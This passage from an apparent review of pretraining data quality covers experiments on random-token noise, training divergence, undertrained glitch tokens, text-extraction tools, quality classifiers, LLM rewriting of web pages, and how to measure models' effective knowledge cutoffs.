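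On clean held-out text, where the loss was around 2.9, training with 5 per cent noise raised the loss by about 0.006 (0.2 per cent) and 20 per cent noise raised it by about 0.03 (1 per cent). Ru and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so the smaller increase could easily come from the random seed, though the larger one probably could not. They also trained a 774-million-parameter model on 5 per cent noise, and its loss was 0.01 to 0.03 above that of a clean run at the three points they report.

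The effect was small partly because the noise was separate from the text. Ru and colleagues appended it after the last clean document, so almost every 1,024-token window the model read was either all text or all noise. A few random tokens are enough to identify the rest of the window as noise, and the model's predictions there need not affect its predictions for ordinary sentences.

A model can also learn almost nothing from random tokens. The best possible loss on evenly distributed noise from GPT-2's vocabulary is ln 50,256, or 10.8, and an untrained model that gives every token the same probability already achieves it. To do better on the particular noise in the training data, the model would have to memorise it, which would make its predictions for text worse. Ru and colleagues show mathematically that below a certain share of noise, memorising it never lowers the overall loss, so the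 best model for the mixture is also the best model for clean text.

The length of training also matters. The models processed nearly 200 billion tokens from a corpus of about 8 billion, so the clean model made about 25 passes over its text. The model trained with 20 per cent noise still made about 20, and the lost passes would have improved it little.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, give a second measurement, with three seeds per condition and much less training. They replaced whole sequences of the C4 web corpus with random tokens and trained models with 160 million parameters. Each training step covered about 65,000 tokens. The table shows the loss on clean text:

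| Share of noise | After 10,000 steps | After 20,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

Training on data with 10 per cent random noise raises the loss by 0.032, about ten times the spread between seeds, so the noise changes the model. Most of the damage occurs because the noise replaces real text. A model trained for 20,000 steps on data that is half noise processes as much real text as the clean model does in 10,000 steps, and its loss is only 0.029 higher. When both models train for 10,000 steps, the difference is 0.191.

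These figures also give a rough estimate of how much compute the noise wasted. Doubling the clean run from 10,000 to 20,000 steps lowers the loss by 0.121, so a clean run would reach a loss of 3.656 after about 8,500 steps. The model trained on half noise took 20,000 steps to reach the same loss, so it wasted about 57 per cent of its compute, compared with the 50 per cent spent on the noise itself. Documents repeated the most harmful number of times wasted about three times their share of compute.

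### The accuracy figures

Ru and colleagues warn that noise may harm a model's performance on later tasks even when the loss barely moves, and mention a 1.5 per cent drop in accuracy. To measure this, they froze each trained model and fitted a small classifier to its output for four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Their results give these average accuracies:

| Noise in pretraining | Linear classifier | Classifier with a hidden layer |
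| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 5% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5%, clustered | 69.8% | 71.1% |

The noise behind the paper's main result did not reduce accuracy, even at 20 per cent. Accuracy fell only for a separate model, trained on noise that clustered around a small part of the vocabulary, and only with the linear classifier. A slightly more flexible classifier recovered all the lost accuracy, so the information was still in the model. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with noise had a lower loss than the clean one, but each condition had only one model, so this result does not justify adding noise on purpose.

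### When noise makes training fail

Rare failures are hard to detect from an average loss. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, studied runs in which the loss rises and doesn't come back down. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 different seeds for each configuration. No run on clean text diverged.

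Unlike Ru and colleagues, they put the noise inside the documents, either between the original tokens or in place of them. They also varied how many distinct tokens the noise contained. Natural noise often contains few. For example, a hash code such as 4f2a9c1e0d uses only digits and a few letters. At 55 per cent noise, runs with 540 million parameters diverged much more often when the noise came from only five tokens than when it came from all 200,000 in the vocabulary. It made no difference whether the five were among the most common tokens in the corpus or never appeared in it. Inserting noise between the original tokens was worse than replacing them.

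They then compared models of different shapes, using inserted five-token noise. Widening the layers had little effect on stability, even when it increased the model from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters. Adding layers made divergence much more likely. In the most extreme case, a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15 per cent of runs at only 5 per cent noise.

Divergence in 15 per cent of runs, or three of 20, is weak evidence that noise causes divergence. If noise had no effect and three of the 40 clean and noisy runs diverged, all three would be in the noisy group about 12 per cent of the time. The trend is much stronger evidence, because divergence became more common with each increase in noise and with greater depth, and at 70 per cent noise all 20 runs of the 540-million-parameter model diverged.

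These failures can be recognised from the model's attention scores. The attention mechanism scores each token against the ones before it and converts the scores into weights. When a score becomes extremely large, nearly all the weight goes to one token and training can break down. At step 1,000, the largest score was above about 1,800 in configurations where noise caused divergence, and above about 4,000 where a learning rate that was too high caused it. A developer whose run fails can use this difference to decide whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate.

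### How the two results fit together

The two experiments mostly tested different conditions. Ru and colleagues used noise from the whole vocabulary and kept it separate from the text, while Zhang and colleagues found that noise is dangerous when it comes from a few tokens and is mixed into the text. Depth explains less of the difference. The 124-million-parameter models had only 12 layers, and none of Zhang and colleagues' 540-million-parameter models, with 10 layers, diverged even at 30 per cent noise. But the 774-million-parameter model had 36 layers, about as many as the model that diverged in 15 per cent of runs at the same 5 per cent noise. It may have remained stable because its noise was milder, or by chance, since a failure that rare would usually not appear in a single run.

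It is less clear why noise drawn from only a few tokens is worse. One possible reason is that a model can learn to predict it. The best loss on noise from five equally likely tokens is ln 5, or 1.6, far below the 12.2 for noise from all 200,000, so a model can reduce its loss by recognising which five tokens are in use. Guo and colleagues found that models trained on noisy text increasingly use earlier noise tokens when predicting later ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

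Zhang and colleagues also chose settings that make failures easier to see. Their peak learning rate was 0.0185, about 30 times that of Ru and colleagues, although their training method lowers the rate for most parameters in wider models. When comparing noise types and model shapes, they used a schedule meant for 15 trillion tokens but stopped after about 5 billion, so the learning rate had hardly begun to fall. They also left out QK-layernorm, a 2023 technique that rescales the vectors used to compute attention scores. When they added it, no run with 540 million parameters diverged at noise levels up to 70 per cent.

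Noise can therefore destabilise training, but QK-layernorm, a known change to the model, has prevented this in tests so far. Few filtered corpora can contain close to 5 per cent random five-token noise, because it would be easy to detect. However, commercial runs are hundreds or thousands of times longer than these tests, and a deep model has many more chances to fail. QK-layernorm also doesn't make up for the text that noise displaces. Among the runs that stayed stable, clean data still gave the lowest loss.

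### Training models to resist noise

Guo and colleagues tried to prepare language models for noise before training them on any text. They used 1,000 small recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, with random, untrained parameters. The networks' output looks like noise but contains faint patterns over long distances. The language model trains briefly on this output, then on the noisy corpus as usual.

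At 50 per cent noise, 500 steps of this preparation lowered the 160-million-parameter model's loss by 0.057. For a model with one billion parameters, 65 million artificial tokens lowered the loss by 0.10 to 0.15. At 15 per cent noise, the prepared model matched the unprepared model's final loss with 49 per cent fewer tokens of ordinary training.

Preparing models on purely random tokens helped little, and preparing them on sequences that copied only the short-range patterns of the networks' output gave almost no gain. The prepared models at first attended more to links between noise tokens than the other models, but within the first 2,000 steps of noisy training they attended to them less. The preparation therefore seems to change how the model learns from noisy text.

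Much of the benefit is unrelated to noise. At 160 million parameters, the preparation lowered the loss by 0.024 on clean C4, more than a third of the gain at 50 per cent noise. When both models trained for twice as long, the gain at 50 per cent noise fell from 0.057 to 0.031. The billion-parameter models were trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens, less than two per parameter, when 20 is usual, so the saving of 49 per cent may be much smaller in a full run. The method also helped on pages that another language model had rated as poor, mostly listings and advertising, so its effect isn't limited to artificial noise.

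### Real encoding errors, scanning errors and typos

Ru, Zhang and Guo all injected random or shuffled tokens, not mis-decoded accents, scanning errors or typos, so their results may not apply to those errors. A typo appears within an ordinary sentence, so the model can't ignore it as it can a window of pure noise. But most of a misspelled word is usually intact, and the model can still learn from the surrounding words.

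Encoding errors should do little harm to predictions for clean text, because they are so regular. If 1 per cent of French pages contain "Ã©" for "é", a model can use the first accent on a page to predict whether later ones will be garbled. Only the first accent is uncertain, and its extra loss on a clean page would be about 0.01. However, garbled pages use more tokens for the same words, so a fixed token budget contains less French. Replacement marks are worse, because they remove letters that the model could have learned from.

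That argument is based on how training works, and it needs to be tested. An experimenter could take a clean French corpus, decode a known share of it with the wrong encoding, train several models, and compare their loss on correct French. The same design would work for mixed Unicode forms, typos and the output of scanning software. Counting how often an error occurs can't replace such a test, because millions of pages with "Ã©" may barely affect a model, while a string that is nearly absent from the training text can cause obvious failures.

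### Tokens that a model never learns

The tokenizer's vocabulary is the closest thing in pretraining to a database's list of permitted values. Developers fix it before training the model, usually from a smaller collection of text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one, so any string that is frequent enough in that collection gets its own token. A permitted value that no row uses is harmless in a database, but if a token's string is almost absent from the model's training data, the model never learns what the token means.

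Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In most models, a training step adjusts a token's input embedding only if the token occurs in that batch of text. The embedding of a token that never occurs keeps its random starting value or, with weight decay, shrinks towards zero. When a user later types that token's string, the model receives an embedding that was never trained on any text.

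*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Cooper and Watkins, 2023) described a set of such strings, now known as glitch tokens, that caused strange failures in GPT-2 and GPT-3. One model reliably insulted Watkins. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at a setting where its output should not vary. The token in the title is a Reddit username. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison) describes a similar case. When a user asked GPT-4 to repeat " davidjl", it answered with strings such as "jndl" or "JDL". The name probably belongs to a Reddit user who had made 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting, and those posts presumably ended up in older training data.

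Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic way to find undertrained tokens. They ranked every token by signs of undertraining in its embedding, then asked the model to repeat each of the 2 per cent with the strongest signs. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1 per cent where it was the obvious answer. In OLMo, an open model whose training tokens they could count, the signs correlated closely with how often each token had occurred in training. Across many models, severely undertrained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary.

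Several of the models had the same tokenizer but different training text, which comes close to an experiment. Land and Bartolo tested about 1,000 suspicious tokens in each:

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX's, built from The Pile | GPT-NeoX 20B, trained on The Pile | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX's, built from The Pile | Pythia 6.7B, trained on The Pile | 14 |
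| GPT-NeoX's, built from The Pile | OLMo 1.7, trained on other text | 178 |

The token for SolidGoldMagikarp failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The models also differ in size and training method, which could affect the comparison, but the most plausible reason for a gap as large as 10 to 178 is a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model.

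### Encoding faults that produce unusable tokens

Some unusable tokens come from inconsistent conversions of the same text. Windows programs traditionally end a line with two characters, a carriage return and a line feed, while most other systems use only the line feed. In Mistral's models, many of the undertrained tokens were runs of punctuation ending in a carriage return. In GPT-2, the carriage return appeared untrained. Land and Bartolo suspect that developers cleaned the line endings at one stage and not at another. Yi, a Chinese model, has tokens such as "nConsequently", probably because a program turned the code for a new line, "\n", into a plain "n" in the tokenizer's data.

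A single document can also add tokens to a tokenizer's vocabulary. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a model for computer code, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace several long tokens to one file, which repeated a piece of dummy Latin to demonstrate long variable names in Java. The same tokenizer has no token for the byte F1 and replaces it with the end-of-document marker, so an unusual character containing that byte could make the model treat the text before it as finished.

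These cases are good evidence that inconsistent encoding changes model behaviour, but the effect is confined to particular strings. Land and Bartolo advise developers to prepare text the same way for the tokenizer, training and use, and to look for undertrained tokens after a small test run.

### Glitch tokens in current models

Developers often reuse a tokenizer for years while their training text changes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, for example, describes a 201,088-token vocabulary that extends GPT-4o's. Land and Bartolo had already found undertrained tokens in GPT-4o, including some that apparently came from Chinese advertisements. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used the embeddings of gpt-oss to infer that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. A commenter objected that the size of an embedding depends on many things besides the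 token's frequency. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports groups of ethically worrying tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B that appear to be overrepresented in training, whereas glitch tokens result from underrepresentation.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest broad measurement of glitch tokens. It tested ten open models on every token in their vocabularies, asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests. The rates ranged from 11.9 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5 per cent for an older Mistral model, with 13.8 per cent for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4.

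These rates don't mean that the problem has grown since 2024, because most of the difference must come from the tests. Tang and colleagues found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. A model can understand a token and still misspell it or miscount its letters, because it receives the whole token as one unit. Counting only the tokens that models failed to repeat gives 6.8 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B and 9.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, but this is still a much looser test than the one from 2024. The model's ability also matters, since Llama 3.1 70B failed on 15,878 tokens with the same vocabulary as the 8B model.

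Tang and colleagues' repair is the better evidence that the tokens themselves cause errors. Their program replaces a glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model. For example, one model misidentified "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a game about building forts, but gave a relevant answer when the name was encoded in different tokens. The replacement fixed 85 per cent of the glitch tokens across the ten models. In five models, average accuracy on questions, copying and code completion involving such strings rose from 45.2 to 67.8 per cent.

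The text was identical before and after, so the choice of token must have caused the difference. Deleting glitch tokens from the tokenizer works badly because longer tokens are built from them. "Infrastructure", for instance, is built from the glitch token "rastructure", and without it the tokenizer splits the word into three pieces, which the model handled worse. About 5 per cent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B cannot be spelled with ordinary tokens, so only a change to the model itself could repair them.

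## Extraction errors and irrelevant text

The program that converts a page to plain text can keep the wrong parts or lose the layout, even when every character in the resulting text is correct. The choice of program has made little difference to models' scores on standard benchmarks, but a large difference to their scores on questions about tables.

### How a page loses its columns

Most large corpora rely on extraction programs with handwritten rules to separate a page's main content from everything else. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. JusText splits the page into blocks and classifies each by its length, its share of links and how many common words like "the" it contains. Resiliparse uses simpler rules and is built for speed. Trafilatura is designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well as prose.

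A database clerk can move a misfielded value to the correct field. Plain text has no separate fields, so a menu or cookie notice that gets past the extraction rules stays in the body text. If only menus and notices survive, the whole document is irrelevant data. The rules can also remove content that should be kept. For example, jusText usually deletes tables of numbers because they contain few common words.

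Suppose the museum's website gives its opening hours in a table, with a blank cell where the museum is closed:

| Day | Summer | Winter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturday | 9–18 | 10–16 |
| Sunday | 10–17 | |
| Monday | | 10–16 |

A program that extracts a timetable with only spaces between cells produces "Day Summer Winter Saturday 9–18 10–16 Sunday 10–17 Monday 10–16". Saturday's hours are still clear, but Sunday and Monday have one time each, which could belong to either season, so the line fits four different timetables. Every value is correct, but the line has lost the blank cells that showed which season the Sunday and Monday times belonged to. Markdown, a simple text format that puts vertical bars between cells, would have kept those blanks.

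Text extractors can garble tables or remove them. In an example from Li and colleagues, resiliparse turned a Pokémon move's power of 80 and accuracy of 90 per cent into "08080 09090%", probably because the page has a hidden sorting number in front of each value. Trafilatura lost the contents of the same table, and jusText removed the table completely.

Code and formulas depend on layout, which extraction can lose. In Python, indentation determines which lines a loop repeats, so code without it may not run or may do something else. A fraction with a + b above the line and c below it can come out as "a + b c". PDF files are even harder to extract text from, because they record where to print each character but often not the reading order. A program that reads straight across a two-column page joins parts of unrelated sentences, and page numbers and running titles can end up in the middle of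 a paragraph.

### Changing only the extractor

Many older corpora, including C4, used the extracted text that Common Crawl supplies. According to *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), DataComp-LM found in 2024 that extracting text with either resiliparse or trafilatura instead raised benchmark scores by at least 2.5 points. Models trained on the two programs' output performed similarly, so DataComp-LM used resiliparse, which is faster. FineWeb's developers used trafilatura.

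Li and colleagues returned to the question with larger models. They ran all three programs on the same crawled pages, then applied DataComp-LM's filters and deduplication to each version. For tables and code, they selected pages likely to contain them before extraction and mixed the extracted text into the training data. Scores are percentages or points out of 100:

| Test | Model and training | Resiliparse | Trafilatura | jusText |
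| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of standard benchmarks | 1 billion parameters, 29 billion tokens | 28.5 | 29.6 | 29.3 |
| Average of standard benchmarks | 7 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens | 42.6 | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Questions about tables | 7 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens | 11.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Writing code | 7 billion parameters, 276 billion tokens | 18.1 | 18.6 | 16.1 |
| Writing code | 7 billion parameters, last 200 billion tokens of a longer run | 25.0 | 24.0 | 21.4 |

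The differences in the benchmark averages are probably noise. Over three runs of the smaller model, resiliparse averaged 28.3 and trafilatura 28.6, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0. The 7-billion-parameter results come from single runs.

The corpora differ greatly despite their similar averages. The same filters may accept or reject a page depending on which program extracted it. Of the pages that passed with at least one program, only 39 per cent passed with more than one. Li and colleagues therefore combined the pages from all three programs, keeping one version of each. With looser filters for two of the programs, this gave 71 per cent more text than resiliparse alone, or up to 58 per cent more after another round of deduplication. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion tokens of the combined text scored 47.6, compared with 47.4 for resiliparse alone.

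The extra text helps when a developer would otherwise run out of new text. In one test, models with a billion parameters trained for about 145 billion tokens on a quarter of the available pages. Models trained on Resiliparse's text went through it 15 times and scored 30.8, while those trained on the largest combined corpus went through it about nine times and scored 33.5. With all the pages available, they went through the two corpora 3.6 and 2.1 times and scored almost equally, which fits the earlier finding that a few passes over a corpus do little harm.

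Ma and colleagues replaced the handwritten rules with a small language model. Their program, MinerU-HTML, divides a page into blocks, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters labels each block as main content or not. The model can output only these labels, so it can't add text that isn't on the page. Running it on every page would take too much compute. Because most websites build their pages from templates, Ma and colleagues grouped pages with the same layout, ran the model on one page per group and turned its labels into rules for the rest, so the model processed only 0.4 per cent of pages.

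They then extracted two Common Crawl dumps with MinerU-HTML and with trafilatura, filtered both versions identically, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens of each. The average score over 13 benchmarks was 50.82 for MinerU-HTML and 49.74 for trafilatura, a gain of 1.08 points. These final scores slightly overstate the gain. The lead averaged 0.66 points over the 15 copies of each model saved during training, and the trafilatura model briefly drew level near the end. A real gain is likely, but its size is uncertain because they reported only one run per corpus.

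### Tables, code and mathematics

The table result is much too large to be explained by the usual variation between runs. The three models trained on the same table pages, which made up 20 per cent of their data, and differed only in how those pages were extracted. A model trained on twice as many tokens without the added pages scored 1.1, so jusText's version of them barely helped with this task. The model trained on Resiliparse's version scored highest even when the test presented tables in other formats, such as Markdown.

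Li and colleagues also used resiliparse's table pages to improve an existing 7-billion-parameter model. They replaced the last phase of its training with a mix containing 20 per cent table pages, then averaged the new parameters with the old ones. Its score on table questions rose from 5.0 to 22.4, while its average on standard benchmarks fell from 56.0 to 55.7. Llama 3 8B had about the same benchmark average but scored 29.3 on the table questions, so the standard benchmarks had not revealed the original model's weakness on tables.

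The evidence is weaker for code. JusText ranked last both times, but the order of resiliparse and trafilatura changed. The models trained from scratch scored 18.9 without the added code pages, better than with any version of those pages. The pages helped only in the last phase of the longer run, where the score without them was 22.5.

Ma and colleagues report detailed scores for structured text, but these compare extracted text with human annotations and don't involve trained models. On a scale from 0 to 1, MinerU-HTML scored 0.91 for code, 0.94 for formulas and 0.74 for tables. Trafilatura scored 0.13, 0.61 and 0.34, and resiliparse scored 0.06, 0.68 and 0.02. Yet resiliparse's tables produced by far the best model in the comparison above. The annotators' tables mark rows and cells, while resiliparse only aligns the values with spaces. A language model can apparently learn a lot from aligned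 values without the markings, provided that the extractor keeps the values.

None of the 13 benchmarks in the *AICC* experiment is devoted to tables, code or mathematics, so the one-point gain may understate the value of better extraction for technical text. Developers of mathematical corpora clearly think extraction matters. *OpenWebMath*, for example, adapted resiliparse to handle formulas. But the formula scores are evidence only about the extracted text, and how much higher scores would improve a model's mathematics is still an open question.

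### Low-quality lines that remain in FineWeb

Even a well-filtered corpus has stray lines. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label 20,000 FineWeb documents line by line. The model could call a line clean or make up a label for what was wrong with it. It produced 547 labels, 142 of which it used only once. The researchers treated the rare labels as clean, checked samples of the others by hand and kept 382, then grouped these into eight categories. In the end, 14 per cent of 328,472 lines counted as low quality:

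| Category | Share of lines |
| --- | --- |
| Formatting, style and errors | 4.0% |
| Bibliographical references | 2.7% |
| Promotion and spam | 2.2% |
| Contact details | 1.2% |
| Navigation | 1.0% |
| Technical specifications | 1.0% |
| Legal and administrative text | 0.9% |
| Offensive content | 0.7% |

Trafilatura evidently removed most menus, since only one line in a hundred is navigation. Many of the remaining lines would not count as errors in a database. A citation or phone number may be accurate and in the right place, and the original labels included "personal opinion" and "emotional content".

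Henriksson and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and used it to score every line in a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb. They removed the worst 8 or 25 per cent, then trained five 124-million-parameter models on each version of the sample. Models trained on the cleaned text had higher HellaSwag scores than those trained on the uncleaned text, and matched the latter's best score about 6,000 steps (32 per cent) earlier. The paper's text gives the final gain as 0.1, but its chart runs only from 0.24 to 0.31, so the gain must be about 0.01, or one percentage point.

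The gain is larger than the spread between runs, so removing the lines changed the models. However, the models scored only about 31 per cent on HellaSwag, where random guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers removed all eight categories together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of broken formatting from that of citations or advertising.

### Why a quality classifier is not a cleaning tool

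Many pipelines go further and rank whole documents with a learned quality classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied the common kind. Its developers choose a small target set that they consider good, such as Wikipedia or a collection of answered questions, and train the classifier to tell target documents from ordinary web pages. Nobody labels any errors. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

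s(x) = p_target(x) / (p_target(x) + p_web(x)),

where the two terms are how common such a document is in the target set and on the web. The developers then keep only the highest-scoring share of the web pages.

This formula gives a document a higher score for being rare on the web as well as for resembling the target. A kind of page that makes up 2 per cent of the target set and 0.5 per cent of the web scores 0.8. Another kind that makes up 10 per cent of the target set and 20 per cent of the web scores only 0.33, although it is five times as common in the target set.

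Nait Saada and colleagues found the same effect in models with 350 million parameters. Stricter filtering usually raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but beyond a certain point it also raised loss on the target set, the text that was supposed to define quality. With two of the targets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss on the target set than no filtering. Much of the benefit seems to come from removing the pages least like the target.

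The same researchers compared the classifier's ranking with a scale of real damage, which they made by shuffling the tokens in a growing share of documents. On that scale, training on less damaged text mostly lowered the loss, even on more damaged text. The classifier's ranking showed no such pattern, and it behaves more like a preference for a subject or style than a measure of damage.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the effect of style more directly in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. Three widely used classifiers all scored the new versions higher. At a common threshold, 5 to 7 per cent of the documents that had originally failed now passed. Some may have deserved to pass if the rewriting also removed clutter, though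 their facts were supposed to stay the same.

Rejected text can also be useful. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss for models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough passes over the data. Adding pages with all their words in random order also lowered the 330-million-parameter model's final loss, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original sample. The result applies when compute is plentiful and text is scarce, and even the "unfiltered" pages had been extracted with resiliparse. Still, a gain from a quality classifier is not evidence that the discarded pages contained errors.

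### Rewriting as repair

Deleting a damaged table also deletes the facts in it. The closest counterpart to repairing a database value is rewriting the page with a language model, as Ardalani and colleagues did for some of their datasets. The rewriter in *RePro* (2025), for example, removes navigation text and image placeholders while keeping the main content.

*DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to decide whether to drop each chunk of up to 1,024 tokens, leave it unchanged or clean it. Cleaning can mean deleting cluttered lines, repairing grammar and broken tables, or adding explanations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens of the resulting text averaged 47.66 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 44.79 for one trained on the raw text. Two methods that rewrite every document scored lower, with RePro's rewriter at 43.27 and the other at 45.00.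 Huang and colleagues suggest that fully rewritten text lacks the variety of natural web pages. In smaller models, mixing good raw text back in raised both methods' scores above the raw-text baseline.

Repair in the strict sense contributed little to the overall gain. In models with 0.5 billion parameters, dropping the worst chunks raised the average from 37.63 to 38.88, more than half of the full system's gain. Deleting cluttered lines raised it to 39.09. Repairing the text of all the remaining chunks then lowered it to 38.22. Adding explanations raised it to 39.59, but these are not repairs, because they add information that the original page never contained. Differences this small may partly be noise.

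Rewriting also seems to help good text more than bad. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) continued training existing models on Portuguese text. At 7 billion parameters, rewriting high-quality documents raised the score by 3.4 points, while rewriting low-quality ones raised it by only 0.5. If rewriting worked mainly by correcting errors, it should help low-quality documents more.

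The main risk is that the rewriter changes the facts. Someone repairing a database can look up the correct value, but the rewriter has only the damaged text and whatever it learned in training. Given the museum's flattened timetable, it could write that the museum is open from 10 to 17 on winter Sundays. This would replace an ambiguous line with a clear but false sentence, leaving no sign of the error for a reader or a later filter to detect.

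Huang and colleagues used a large language model to compare original texts with rewritten versions. The rewriting method that encouraged free expansion lost information and introduced false facts more often than the other methods, yet models trained on its output beat those trained on the raw text on most knowledge benchmarks. A higher benchmark average therefore does not guarantee that the rewriter has kept the facts, and developers need to check the new text against the old.

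## Outdated records

An outdated page can pass every filter described so far. A page that lists opening hours a museum changed years ago may still be well written, correctly encoded, free of navigation menus and unique in the corpus. Old pages make models give outdated answers, but several faults can produce the same wrong answer, and each needs its own remedy.

### When an old text becomes an error

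An outdated row in a database is an error, such as last year's salary in a table of current salaries. But a 2012 news article that names a city's mayor remains correct about 2012. It leads to an error only when a model gives that name to someone asking who the mayor is now. Deleting the article would be a poor repair because the model would lose a correct fact about the past.

A model can give an outdated answer for four reasons:

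| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The corpus has nothing newer | The museum changed its hours after the last crawl | Newer text, or a web search |
| Older text outnumbers newer text | A hundred copies of the page give the old hours and ten give the new ones | Removing old copies or repeating new ones |
| The text has no dates | Both versions are in the corpus, and neither shows when it was written | Adding dates to the training text |
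| The model has learned both answers but gives the old one | It gives the new hours only when the question names the year | A different training order, or a more precise question |

With a hundred old copies, ten new ones and no dates, the loss is lowest when the model gives the new hours a probability of 10/110, or 9 per cent. If every copy began with its year, the model could learn which hours belong to which year. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, measure the value of a date by how far it can lower the loss. In the museum example, the year settles the hours completely, so the saving is

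−(100/110) · ln(100/110) − (10/110) · ln(10/110) ≈ 0.30

at the point where the page gives the hours. But a date in the training text doesn't help much if the user's question has no date and the model still falls back on the commoner answer.

### The effective cutoff

Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date they stopped collecting text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure closely how misleading that date can be. It defines a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version of that source that the model predicts best.

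"Dated Data" estimates a model's effective cutoff using monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. It measures the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on the first 512 tokens of each version. For each month, it discards the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the values and averages the rest. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average.

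Models trained on The Pile best predicted the Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of The Pile's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models' training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but they best predicted the versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that training text for Wikipedia pages and near copies of them, and matched each to the closest monthly version. More than 80 per cent matched versions from before 2023.

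Pretraining data contains outdated records for at least two reasons. One is that new crawls contain old pages. A Common Crawl dump from 2023, for example, has many Wikipedia texts in versions from as far back as 2016. The other is that deduplication misses near duplicates, such as two copies that differ only in their citation numbers. RefinedWeb excludes wikipedia.org, yet a model trained only on RefinedWeb had an effective cutoff of about January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

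Pythia, a family of models trained on The Pile, also has a version trained on deduplicated text, and comparing the two is close to an experiment. The Pile included its March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and deduplication removed the extra copies. This gave the scattered older versions more influence, so the effective cutoff moved earlier and the low point became less sharp.

Cheng and colleagues rescaled every perplexity curve to run from 0 to 1, so the curves don't show how much better a model predicts its best month than its worst. Perplexity also reflects wording and layout, so an effective cutoff of 2019 doesn't mean that a model will answer every question as of 2019. Within the Pythia and LLaMA families, small and large models had the same effective cutoff.

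### Newer models

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested more recent models by asking them about the news. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles, then checked these by hand and kept 1,713. The questions cover events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. They used a statistical method to find the dates when a model's answers suddenly became worse. The method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

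| Model | Declared cutoff | Dates at which answers became worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |

Asking the models for their own cutoff was no help. Grok-4 put it a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021.

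Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's drop in February 2023 may mark the end of its original pretraining data, with only limited updates afterwards. But Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 and two Mistral models also became worse within a week of that date. Four companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting text in the same week, so the questions or the news coverage probably changed. The later drops are better evidence of when pretraining data ends, and the ten-month gap for gpt-oss-120b is hard to explain by a change in questions or coverage. Even so, a drop may partly reflect training to refuse questions about recent events.

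These results also don't replicate *Dated Data*. The Wikipedia test shows which of several versions of a page dominates, but a news event has no earlier version, so these results can only show when newer text runs out.

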